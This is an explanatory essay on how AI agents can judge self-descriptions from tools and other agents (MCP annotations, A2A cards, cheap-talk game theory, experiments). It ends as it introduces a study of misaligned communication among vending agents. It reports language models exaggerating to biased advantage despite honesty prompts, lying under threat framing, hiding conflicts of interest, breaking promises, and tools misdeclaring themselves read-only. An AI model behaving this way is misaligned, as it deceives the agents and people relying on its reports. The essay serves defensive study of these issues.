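# When AI agents should believe what other agents and tools say about themselves

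## What tools and agents say about themselves, and what makes a claim informative

AI agents increasingly pass work to tools and other agents that their own developers did not build. An agent chooses among them mostly by reading text, which usually comes from the provider of the tool or agent. Such text includes self-descriptions, which are statements that a tool or agent makes about its own identity, abilities, reliability or intentions. The reader often cannot check a self-description before acting on it. Economists have long studied the same problem in job markets, as biologists have in animal displays.

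Suppose an agent reviewing a commercial contract needs a summary of the indemnification clauses, which settle who must cover whose losses. It searches a public registry, finds three other agents that list this skill, reads their listings and picks one. The chosen agent returns a clean, well-organised summary that is wrong, because it runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose without reliably tracking which party indemnifies which. There is no error message or delay to reveal the problem. This example is adapted from *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), where the agent finds only one listing. Having three to compare does not help, since a good provider and a bad one can publish the same words. Errors become more likely when agents delegate in chains. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the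 final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

### Tools, agents and their listings

Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, describe an AI agent as a language model that has memory and tools and decides for itself what to do, whereas a conventional program follows fixed steps. A tool is anything the model can call to look something up or change something, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company database. Without tools, a model can only write out steps for a person to carry out, and "you become its hands", as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*.

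The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. The provider of a tool runs a server. A client inside the AI application asks the server for a list of its tools and gives the list to the language model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, but recommends that a person be able to refuse any call. Each entry in the list has a name and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. The provider may add a display title, a description in ordinary prose, icons, an output schema and annotations about behaviour. The prose is the tool description in the narrow sense, and it is the natural place for a provider to argue for using its tool.

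The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers delegation from one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and it has been part of the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside MCP, since August 2026. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) stresses that the caller cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It sees an agent card instead, a machine-readable file that the provider publishes at a fixed place on its web domain. The A2A project compares the card to a business card. It gives the agent's name, provider and address, the protocol features it supports, and a list of skills with descriptions, keywords and, often, sample requests. An agent that routes work reads the skills to decide where to send it, so Ghumare calls the samples "closer to product copy than to documentation". The protocol also gives the skills no formal meaning.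 Matching a task to a skill therefore depends on a language model's judgement or on routing rules that the developer writes, as Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide.

The claims in these listings fall into four groups.

| Claim | Where it appears in MCP | Where it appears in A2A | When a false claim comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who I am | Server name and version | Agent name, provider, version | Perhaps never, without outside evidence |
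| What I can do | Name, description, schemas | Skills, protocol features | Wrong format: at the first call. Wrong answer: only if someone checks |
| How reliable I am | No field | No field | After many checked results |
| What I will do | Annotations, such as "read-only" | No field | After the act, if at all |

The contract agent needed the information missing from the empty row. A provider can type "99% accurate" into a description, but neither format has a field for the figure, the inputs on which it holds or the evidence behind it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, defines skills as behaviours that an agent is "likely to succeed at" and gives no number. Mittal sketches a fuller entry, which would list a reliability of about 0.91 for summarising indemnification clauses, measured on a named benchmark of stated size and date. It would also state that accuracy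 falls on texts longer than roughly 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that the figures apply to version 3.2 of the underlying system, and that they expire after thirty days. The expiry date matters because a provider can replace the model behind a listing without changing the listing.

In both formats, claims about form are much easier to check. When an MCP provider publishes an output schema, the server must return results that fit it, and the client can test every result. If a card says that an agent streams its responses, the client can test that the first time it uses the agent. These tests check only form, so the faulty contract summary would have passed them all.

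### What the MCP specification says about trust

MCP's annotations are fields for claims about how a tool behaves. A provider can use them to state that a tool is read-only, that its changes are not destructive, that repeating a call is safe, or that the tool stays within a closed domain. Clients can use these claims to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation before calling the tool.

The Model Context Protocol specification says that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The general safety principles in its November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) are somewhat broader, covering "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the project's documentation for programmers, extends the warning even to a tool's display title. The Model Context Protocol's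 *Overview* (2026) explains that clients and servers report their own names and versions, that the protocol does not verify them, and that developers should not rely on them for security decisions.

The designers of these annotations saw this problem during the original review. According to a March 2026 post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could make use of a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The group agreed as a compromise that every annotation is a hint, that clients should treat hints as untrusted by default, and that each client can weigh them using the information it has about the server. The maintainers acknowledge that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's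 files anyway. For a guarantee, they point developers to network controls and to sandboxing, which means running the tool in an environment where it cannot do such damage.

If a provider supplies no annotations, the client is supposed to assume by default that the tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. A reassuring annotation can therefore remove a confirmation step that the client might otherwise require, and a malicious provider wants that step gone at least as much as an honest one does. But few providers have any reason to call a harmless tool destructive, so a client can act on that warning even from a stranger.

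The rule depends on what "trusted" means, and the client has to decide that. According to the same post, most clients in practice treat everything installed as trusted. The maintainers also concede that the Model Context Protocol cannot enforce its safety principles at the protocol level. An agent that meets a provider for the first time needs some other basis for deciding what to believe.

### Senders, receivers and four kinds of signal

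Game theory has a standard model for this situation. A sender knows something about itself that a receiver does not. In the contract example, the hidden fact is whether an agent can do the job, and the receiver knows, at best, how common capable agents are. The sender sends a message, then the receiver revises its belief and acts. The outcome for both depends on the action and the hidden fact. Good and bad senders pool when they all send the same message, and the receiver learns nothing from it. They separate when they send different messages, which lets the receiver tell them apart, though many real cases fall somewhere in between.

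Whether senders pool or separate depends largely on how much they would lose by sending a false message. Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds nobody, and that nobody can verify. A café sign that promises the best coffee in town is cheap talk, and so is most of the prose in a tool description.

A costly signal costs more to send if the sender lacks the claimed quality. With a five-year warranty on a washing machine, for example, the maker of a machine that keeps breaking down will pay for many more repairs than the maker of a reliable one, so only the second can comfortably offer the warranty. The warranty is informative because of this difference in cost. An expensive advertisement would not help a customer choose between the machines if both makers could buy it at the same price and would gain the same from it.

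An index is a signal physically or causally tied to the quality it shows, so nobody can give it without having that quality. For example, swinging a heavy suitcase onto a luggage rack shows strength, because someone without that strength could not do it.

Lastly, verifiable disclosure is a statement that the receiver can check, though checking may take time or money. If a landlord advertises a flat as 60 square metres, any tenant with a tape measure can check. The tenant often will not bother, but the landlord cannot count on that.

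All four have counterparts among agents. A correct answer to a test question comes close to an index of ability if the caller chose the question and the agent could not have found the answer elsewhere. Mittal proposes that a reliability figure should point to an evaluation that others can rerun, and treats this as a costly signal because a poor provider could not easily imitate it. It seems closer to verifiable disclosure, since it is convincing only because someone might repeat the test. Mittal acknowledges that when the test data are private or the outputs vary between runs, a second run may settle little, and the caller must again rely on somebody's word.

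### A test for any claim

A claim is informative only if senders for whom it is true make it more often than senders for whom it is false. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the receiver's odds, before reading the claim, that the sender has the quality. The likelihood ratio is the share of senders with the quality who make the claim, divided by the share of senders without the quality who make it. The posterior odds are the odds the receiver should hold after reading the claim.

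Suppose that half the tools in a registry are capable of a task, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. If 95% of the capable tools and 90% of the incapable ones carry the claim "accurate on legal text", the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The claim then raises the probability that a tool is capable from 50% to about 51%. If only 10% of the incapable tools carry the claim, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to about 90%. The two cases differ only in how many incapable tools carry the claim, which a reader cannot see in the text of a single listing.

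The absence of a claim is also evidence. In the first registry, 5% of the capable tools and 10% of the incapable ones omit the claim, so a tool without it has only a one in three probability of being capable. When nearly every tool makes a claim, its presence barely raises the probability that a tool is capable, but its absence can still lower that probability noticeably.

The prior matters as much as the ratio. Where only one tool in ten is capable, the stronger claim, with its ratio of 9.5, raises belief from 10% to about 51%, the same level the nearly worthless claim produced in the even market. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the stakes. If the caller gains G from a correct summary and loses L from a wrong one, delegating is worthwhile when the probability of a correct summary exceeds L/(G + L). When the loss is nine times the gain, this threshold is 90%. In the even market,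 the stronger claim would raise the probability barely above that, even if capable tools never erred.

A receiver can multiply the likelihood ratios of the claims in a description only if those claims are independent given the tool's true quality. They usually aren't, because a provider willing to write one false claim will usually write five, so the fifth adds almost no evidence to the first.

Mittal points out that language models judge their own competence poorly, so an agent that writes its own description can be sincere and wrong. Such a mistake lowers the likelihood ratio just as a lie would, because the ratio doesn't depend on motive.

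The ratio also changes once receivers start to rely on it. Mittal gives a short proof for the case where descriptions cost nothing to write and every provider gains when callers think better of it. If callers think better of tools with one description than of tools with another, providers using the second will gain by copying the first, so the difference cannot last. Callers can then no longer tell providers apart and can only assume average quality, so providers gain nothing by being reliable, a decline that economists call a market for lemons. In Mittal's model, an honest outcome becomes possible when keeping up a false claim costs a provider more than the claim brings in, as long as good providers can still afford to prove themselves. The proof assumes that providers write whatever is most profitable, and it uses no data from real registries. Some real providers have scruples, and their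 interests don't always conflict with callers' interests, so researchers have to measure how far the ratio is above 1 in an actual market.

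## An adviser with a bias: how much costless advice can reveal

In Mittal's market every provider wants callers to think as well of it as possible. Many advisers want callers to overrate them only up to a point. Suppose a translation agent knows what share of a batch of contracts it can translate well, and a client agent decides what share to send it. The client wants to send exactly that share and give the rest to a human translator. The translation agent earns a fee per contract, so it wants somewhat more than that share. It doesn't want the whole batch, because it must refund the contracts it spoils. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a sender can convey when its messages don't directly affect either side's payoff.

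In the standard example of their model, the state s (here the share that the agent can translate well) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The sender sees s and sends a message. The receiver reads the message and chooses an action a, here the share it sends. Their losses are:

receiver's loss = (a − s)²

sender's loss = (a − s − b)²

The receiver therefore wants a to equal s, and the sender wants it to equal s + b, where b is the bias. Because the losses are squared, missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. Both sides know b and the rules of the game, but the receiver doesn't know s.

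### Why honest numbers unravel

If the bias b is 0.12 and the client believes any number it reads, an agent that can handle 0.50 of the batch will say 0.62 and get exactly what it wants. A client that notices this will subtract 0.12 from every report, but then the agent will say 0.74, and the client will have to subtract 0.24. A cleverer code does not help, because if every state had its own message and the client could decode them all, an agent in state s would send the message for state s + b. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

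Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the agent can say only "low" or "high", and the client sends 0.13 of the batch after "low" and 0.63 after "high". An agent whose true share is 0.20 would like to receive 0.32, which is 0.19 away from 0.13 and 0.31 away from 0.63, so it says "low". An agent whose true share is 0.30 would like 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it says "high". Each would prefer to overstate its share a little, but the only overstatement available is a large one. Agents switch from "low" to "high" at a true share of 0.26. The client has no reason to change its behaviour either, since 0.13 and 0.63 are the midpoints of the ranges 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1.

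The sender always picks the available action nearest to s + b, so the states that share a message form an interval. There can be only finitely many intervals, because the receiver's actions must lie at least 2b apart. If u and v are neighbouring actions, with v the higher, the sender is indifferent between them in the state (u + v)/2 − b, and only states below that point lead to u. Since u is the average of those states, it cannot exceed (u + v)/2 − b, so v − u ≥ 2b. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions than those used here. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect steps in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

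### How many intervals fit

Call the boundaries between intervals t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. The receiver's best action in each interval is the midpoint:

a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2

A sender exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the actions on either side, so its ideal action lies halfway between them:

t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1})/2

Putting the midpoints into the second equation and rearranging gives:

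t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is thus longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The first length is then (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. It has to be positive, so N intervals fit only if N(N − 1) is smaller than 1/(2b). The greatest number that fits is

N(b) = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

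For b = 0.12, the limit 1/(2b) is about 4.17. Two intervals fit because 2 × 1 = 2 is below the limit, but three do not because 3 × 2 = 6 is above it. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.74, as in the example. For b = 0.08, the limit is 6.25, so three intervals just fit. Their lengths are 0.013, 0.333 and 0.653, with cuts at 0.013 and 0.347.

At b = 1/4 the limit falls to 2, and even two intervals no longer fit. A sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.25. If it revealed its state it would get 0, and if it sent the same message as every other state it would get 0.5, which is just as close. When the bias is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver always chooses 0.5. A seller that wants to be chosen regardless of the truth has a bias well above 1/4.

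Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, since a sender has no reason to send informative messages to a receiver that ignores them. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and two agents may do much worse. At b = 0.12, the receiver's average loss is 0.083 under babbling, 0.035 with two intervals and zero with full honesty. The sender's average loss exceeds the receiver's by b² in each case, so full honesty is best for the sender too. Before learning the state, the sender would commit to telling the truth if it could, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

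Because the intervals lengthen in the direction of the bias, low claims are more precise than high ones. A client therefore learns much more when an agent admits to a weakness than when it praises itself. With b = 0.08, for example, the highest message covers the whole range from 0.347 to 1.

### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the sender's role. Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, the bias and the sender's aim, and asked for one short message without explanation. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The prompt had three versions: one was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one said that accurate and honest communication was important. Every combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 states.

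The researchers fixed this design in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and made 12,000 calls to them. They then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. These models and some further prompts brought the total to 39,569 calls. The receiver was a statistical decoder, not a language model. It learned from the recorded messages and states what each sender's messages implied, then chose the best action.

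The main measure, normalised mutual information, is 1 when the messages show which twentieth of the scale the state lies in, and 0 when they reveal nothing. The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in the best equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
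| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Where there was a bias, the models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. They revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but the decline was slow. The results were almost the same for all three prompts.

These figures measure how much a receiver could work out, and a sender can score highly on them while making false statements. Typically the models announced the state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports across all three prompts were within 0.002 of that sum, so the models exaggerated even when the prompt asked for honesty. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state, which leaves the sender with a loss of b² and no benefit from exaggerating. A receiver who takes the number at face value loses b² instead, and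 the sender gets exactly what it wants. At b = 0.12 that loss is 0.014, less than half the 0.035 that a careful receiver would lose with a fully strategic sender in the best equilibrium.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether the models were unable to play the equilibrium or could play it but didn't. They told the models that the equilibrium consists of intervals and how many there are, but left them to work out the boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without reasoning in at most 0.5%. No reasoning model adopted the equilibrium without the hint.

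The formula for the cuts is well known and may have been in the models' training data. As a control, the researchers gave a false hint that stated two more intervals than can exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the stated number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. This is some evidence that Gemini computed the answer, while GPT-5.5 may have produced a division for whatever number it was given.

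The evidence about inclination is weaker than it looks. The hint raised the sender's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because the decoder had already learned how each sender talked. Against such a receiver, a sender that reveals everything loses b², while one that speaks in intervals loses b² plus the receiver's error. Speaking clearly therefore reduced the sender's loss, though the models could not have known this because the prompts did not describe the decoder. The researchers conclude that the experiment does not show what the models would do when vagueness would reduce their loss.

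They also report an error that at first reversed their result. The original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked for bare decimals, but the hint led some models to write interval labels or ranges. The decoder read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven intervals exactly in 80% of its messages, yet the analysis classed it as a crude sender with two intervals and an information score of 0.17. When the researchers decoded labels, ranges and single values separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53. A client agent with a similar flaw would have treated an informative partner's messages as meaningless. The researchers also added a check with no fitted decoder, which tests whether the interval in the text is a correct one and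 contains the state. The percentages for the hint experiments come from that check.

### People overcommunicate too

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a version of the game with students, most of them undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9, and the sender wanted that number to exceed the state by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Partners never met twice, so nobody could build a reputation. The correlation between states and messages fell from 0.92 at the smallest bias to 0.39 at the largest. The theory also predicts a fall, but to zero at a bias of 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling. Receivers were also too trusting at that bias, because their actions had a correlation of 0.54 with the messages when the theory again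 predicts zero.

This extra communication did not help the receivers. At the largest bias they earned an average of 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. For a session of 31 rounds at this bias, Cai and Wang calculated what receivers would have earned by responding to the actual messages in different ways. They would have earned 58.2 points by believing every message and 71.6 by ignoring them all. The best response would have earned them 76.6, by choosing 6 after a message of 9, 4 after a 7, 3 after a 5 or a 3, and 2 after a 1. The messages were therefore useful only to a receiver who knew roughly how much to discount them.

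The right discount was hard to find because senders had different habits, and no single discount suited them all. Of the 32 participants in that session, two mostly told the truth when they were senders, eight mostly named the action they wanted, and ten mostly sent 9 whatever the state. Four chose messages well suited to how receivers behaved, and the remaining eight followed no clear pattern. The language models resemble the eight who named the action they wanted. Since nearly all the models followed the same rule, a single correction would work for nearly all of them.

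Neither side moved towards the equilibrium over the 31 rounds, so experience did not remove the effect. The effect also does not seem to come from deference to experts, because it persisted in a further session where senders had only a noisy signal of the state. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants.

### When lying has a price

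One explanation is that people find lying costly even when nobody can punish them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to the Crawford–Sobel model. In the paper's main example, a sender that claims x when the truth is s incurs a cost of k(x − s)², where k scales the cost. The cost may come from random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. Strictly speaking, this makes the message a costly signal.

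The cost lets receivers learn more, but it does not make the claims accurate. Receivers expect inflated claims and discount them, so a sender that reported the plain truth would seem worse than it is. Each sender therefore inflates its claim and incurs the cost without deceiving anyone. Senders near the top of the scale have no room left to inflate, so they all make the highest possible claim, and receivers cannot tell them apart however large k is.

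With b = 0.12 again and k = 1, misstating the truth by some amount hurts the sender as much as missing its ideal action by that amount. In equilibrium, when the true state is below about 0.83, the sender exaggerates by about 0.12, or less near the bottom of the scale, and the receiver can recover the true state. Above 0.83, the sender always claims 1, and the receiver answers with about 0.92. The receiver's average loss is about 0.0004, compared with 0.035 under cheap talk. More generally, away from the bottom of the scale, the sender exaggerates by about b/k, so halving the penalty for lying, k, doubles the exaggeration. Communication stays informative as long as b is below k + 1/4, compared with 1/4 for cheap talk.

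Some experimental evidence supports this account. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders talk, burn money to gain credibility, or do both. The senders preferred plain talk, and those in high states began to burn money only when interests diverged further. Kartik's model fitted the data best of those they compared.

The benchmark results are compatible with the idea that training in honesty gives a language model a high k, since at k = 1 the theory predicts almost the same rule that the models followed, truth plus bias. They are equally compatible with a simpler explanation, that the models had no reluctance to lie and may have been assuming a literal reader. Kartik shows that if a receiver takes messages literally with probability q, the sender behaves as though it had an aversion to lying of strength k = q/(1 − q), because it does not want a literal reader to overshoot the sender's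 own ideal. The sender's best claim to a literal reader is therefore the truth plus the bias. The request for honesty hardly changed the models' answers, which seems to favour this second explanation.

### When the receiver does not know the bias

In both the theory and the benchmark, the sender's bias b is common knowledge, but a client agent usually has to guess it. If senders report the truth plus their bias and the client subtracts the average bias, the client's average loss equals the variance of the bias across senders. With the benchmark's five biases equally common, the client would subtract 0.05 and its average loss would be only 0.002. If the bias were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average loss would be 0.083, no better than ignoring the report. A client therefore doesn't need to know each sender's bias if it knows that the biases fall within a narrow range.

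That calculation also assumes that senders behave the same way when their motives are hidden. Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* reports an experiment in which they did not. An expert knew which of two options was better for a buyer and earned a commission if the buyer chose either one, but nothing if the buyer walked away. Experts with a larger commission on one option lied more when the buyer was unsure of their incentives. Experts with equal commissions tended to recommend the option that biased experts were not paid more to sell, even when it was worse, because buyers were less suspicious of it. Buyers did not discount these recommendations enough, although they discounted slightly too much when they knew an expert's bias. Disclosure helped here, but Chung and Harbaugh contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and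 Moore, in which advisers lied more after disclosing a conflict of interest, possibly because disclosure made exaggeration feel permissible.

Asking a second adviser may not solve the problem. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private preferences sent messages to one receiver at the same time. Both exaggerated, and did so more as the rounds went on, until communication broke down.

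A language model's bias can also depend on instructions that the client never sees. The benchmark's prompts stated a payoff and left the model to choose its words, but a real provider can tell its agent what to say. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) used the game Twenty Questions to test how much the framing of such instructions matters. When the questioner was ready to name the secret object, the researchers copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that denied every object had to be lying in one of the copies. The models kept to the rules under neutral instructions. When the prompt presented losing as a threat to the model's existence, Qwen-3-235B gave false denials in 42% of cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 26.7%, while GPT-4o gave none. A client that knew which model a sender runs on could therefore infer something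 about its honesty under pressure, but the client usually has to rely on the sender to identify its own model.

Hidden bias can come from a model's own values as well as from the provider's instructions. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines cases in which those values shape a model's answers without disclosure. In one task, a user choosing between two companies, one of which made the model, asks for research papers relevant to the choice. A second model then judges whether the answer discloses that this connection influenced it, only mentions the conflict of interest, or denies any effect. The client and the provider that deployed the agent may both be unaware of such a bias, so even a provider's sincere statement of its agent's incentives can be incomplete.

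A receiver that can question the sender has more options than one that can only read its listing. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied twelve models whose recommendations favoured sponsored products. When the user added a request of about thirty tokens, the effect disappeared in every model, except that the request did not offer this protection against harmful sponsored products. A client agent can easily use the same tactic by asking for a comparison instead of a recommendation. But unless it has reason to think that the sender's bias is small, or that the sender would lose something by lying, it should give a favourable answer little more weight than silence.

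## Agents that announce plans and send business email to rivals

The translation agent reported a fact that its message could not change. An agent that announces a plan can still decide what to do afterward, and its decision may depend on whether anyone believed it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) proposed two tests for such announcements. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

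Suppose Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together and can choose from three equally good restaurants. Susan says she is going to the second one. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects to find him there and so wants to go. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe she was going to the second. For these two reasons, Roberto can rely on her announcement even though she gives up nothing by making it and it does not bind her.

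### A promise of effort and a promise to hunt stag

Promises are harder to believe when interests conflict. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Susan and Roberto each choose between high and low effort on a joint project. Each cell gives Susan's payoff, then Roberto's.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

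Low effort earns Susan one point more than high effort, whatever Roberto does. Her promise of high effort is not self-committing, because she would gain by breaking it even if he believed her. It is also not self-signalling, because his high effort would earn her two extra points even when she plans to shirk. Roberto learns nothing from the promise, and he would choose low effort even if he trusted it.

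In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis promises to hunt stag and Calliope believes her, Calliope will hunt stag too. Artemis then gets 9 by keeping her promise and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. The economist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the promise still conveys no information. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope goes after the stag but only 7 when they compete for rabbits. She wants Calliope to believe the promise whether or not she means it, so it is not self-signalling. Calliope has a lot to lose from misplaced trust, so hunting stag is her better choice only if the chance that Artemis will join her is above 7/8.

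Farrell and Rabin took this objection seriously but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway. Farrell had argued earlier that much depends on timing. If Artemis has already settled on rabbits, her promise only serves to keep Calliope away from them. If she speaks before choosing, Calliope's trust gives her a reason to choose stag.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play in pairs that changed every round. One player in each pair sent a written message about their action, either before or after choosing it. In the table, "cooperating" means hunting stag or, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing the action that is better for both players if both choose it. The likelihood ratio, calculated from Charness's counts, is the rate at which cooperating senders said they would cooperate or had cooperated, divided by the same rate for other senders.

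| Game and order | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that proved true | All senders who cooperated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, message first | 95% | 94% | 91% | 1.6 |
| Stag Hunt, choice first | 82% | 57% | 47% | 1.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |

Most rabbit hunters also promised to hunt stag, whether they sent the message before or after choosing, so the promise did little to distinguish them from stag hunters. It was far more reliable when the message came first, because far more senders then hunted stag. Without messages, players hunted stag only 35% of the time. Talk seems to have worked mainly by changing what senders did, and much less by revealing plans they already had. An agent weighing such a promise should therefore find out, if it can, whether the sender has already chosen.

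Announcements were less reliable in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), which let both players send messages at once in a Stag Hunt with similar payoffs. Charness reports that their players announced stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time. Even when both had announced stag, they chose it only half the time. In a variant where a rabbit hunter had nothing to gain from the other player's choice, players chose stag 96% of the time after both had announced it, which supports Aumann's argument. But when Charness reran the first game with a single sender, players chose stag 90% of the time, so the format or the participants may matter as much as the payoffs.

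### What changes when agents meet again

Repetition can make a promise of effort self-committing. Suppose that Susan and Roberto each follow the rule of making a high effort until the other shirks, and a low effort ever after. Keeping to the rule earns 7 points a round, while breaking it earns 8 once and 6 from then on. If the chance of another round is always δ, keeping to it is at least as good when

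7/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A promise to follow the rule is then worth keeping if the other side believes it.

The promise is still not self-signalling, because a sender that intends to shirk gains two points in the first round if the receiver trusts it. Farrell and Rabin make the same argument about two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut their output. The promise would become self-signalling if the sender lost more than two points by breaking it, for example through a formal penalty to its reputation.

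### Steadier play among small models

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play repeated games in pairs. The models were versions of Qwen, Gemma, Falcon and Granite with seven to nine billion parameters. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony. In Snowdrift, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator but does better cooperating alone than if both defect. In Harmony, cooperating is always best. All four games used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, arranged differently. The experiment presented each game in six framings, such as business or friendship. Each game lasted ten rounds, but the agents did not know this. In half the games, each agent sent one short sentence before every round. The experiment ran 100 pairs for each combination of conditions, or 19,200 pairs in total.

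Agents switched between their two actions at 63.8% of opportunities without messages and 18.9% with them. The drop was significant in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, while switching rose significantly in five. Much of the drop came from Qwen and Granite, which switched more than 90% of the time without messages. Most of their agents alternated, even in Harmony, where alternating makes no sense. Messages also raised average payoffs in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose from 42% to 72%.

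None of this shows that the messages were true. The measure counts only changes in action, so an agent that promised to cooperate before each of the ten rounds and defected every time would count as perfectly steady. Agents were also prompted not to disclose their actions or strategy in their messages, so many messages may have contained no promise to check.

Even irrelevant text could make the models less likely to switch choices. The researchers replayed recorded games with different text before each choice and used the model's probabilities to calculate how likely it was to switch. Compared with no message, filler beginning "The sky is blue" made three of the four models less likely to switch. The effect was about as large as that of the partner's real message in Falcon, and larger in Granite. But the same filler made all four models more likely to switch when the prompt attributed it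 to the partner, so the models responded to what a partner appeared to say.

Testing honesty requires comparing announcements with actions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) does this for nine frontier models in six one-shot games, played in groups of three to ten, and concludes that the models easily break public promises for their own benefit. *When Agents Lie* (2026) extends the comparison to repeated games and adds a private planning stage, which helps to distinguish agents that planned to break their promises from agents that changed their minds. Farrell's point about timing depends on this distinction.

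### A year of email between vending businesses

In these games the researchers decide when agents talk and what they can do. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a freer setting, Vending-Bench Arena, which the company Andon Labs maintains. Typically four agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and can see its rivals' prices and stock levels. Agents can email one another privately and transfer money or goods. Each agent's score depends on its own profit, and its instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception.

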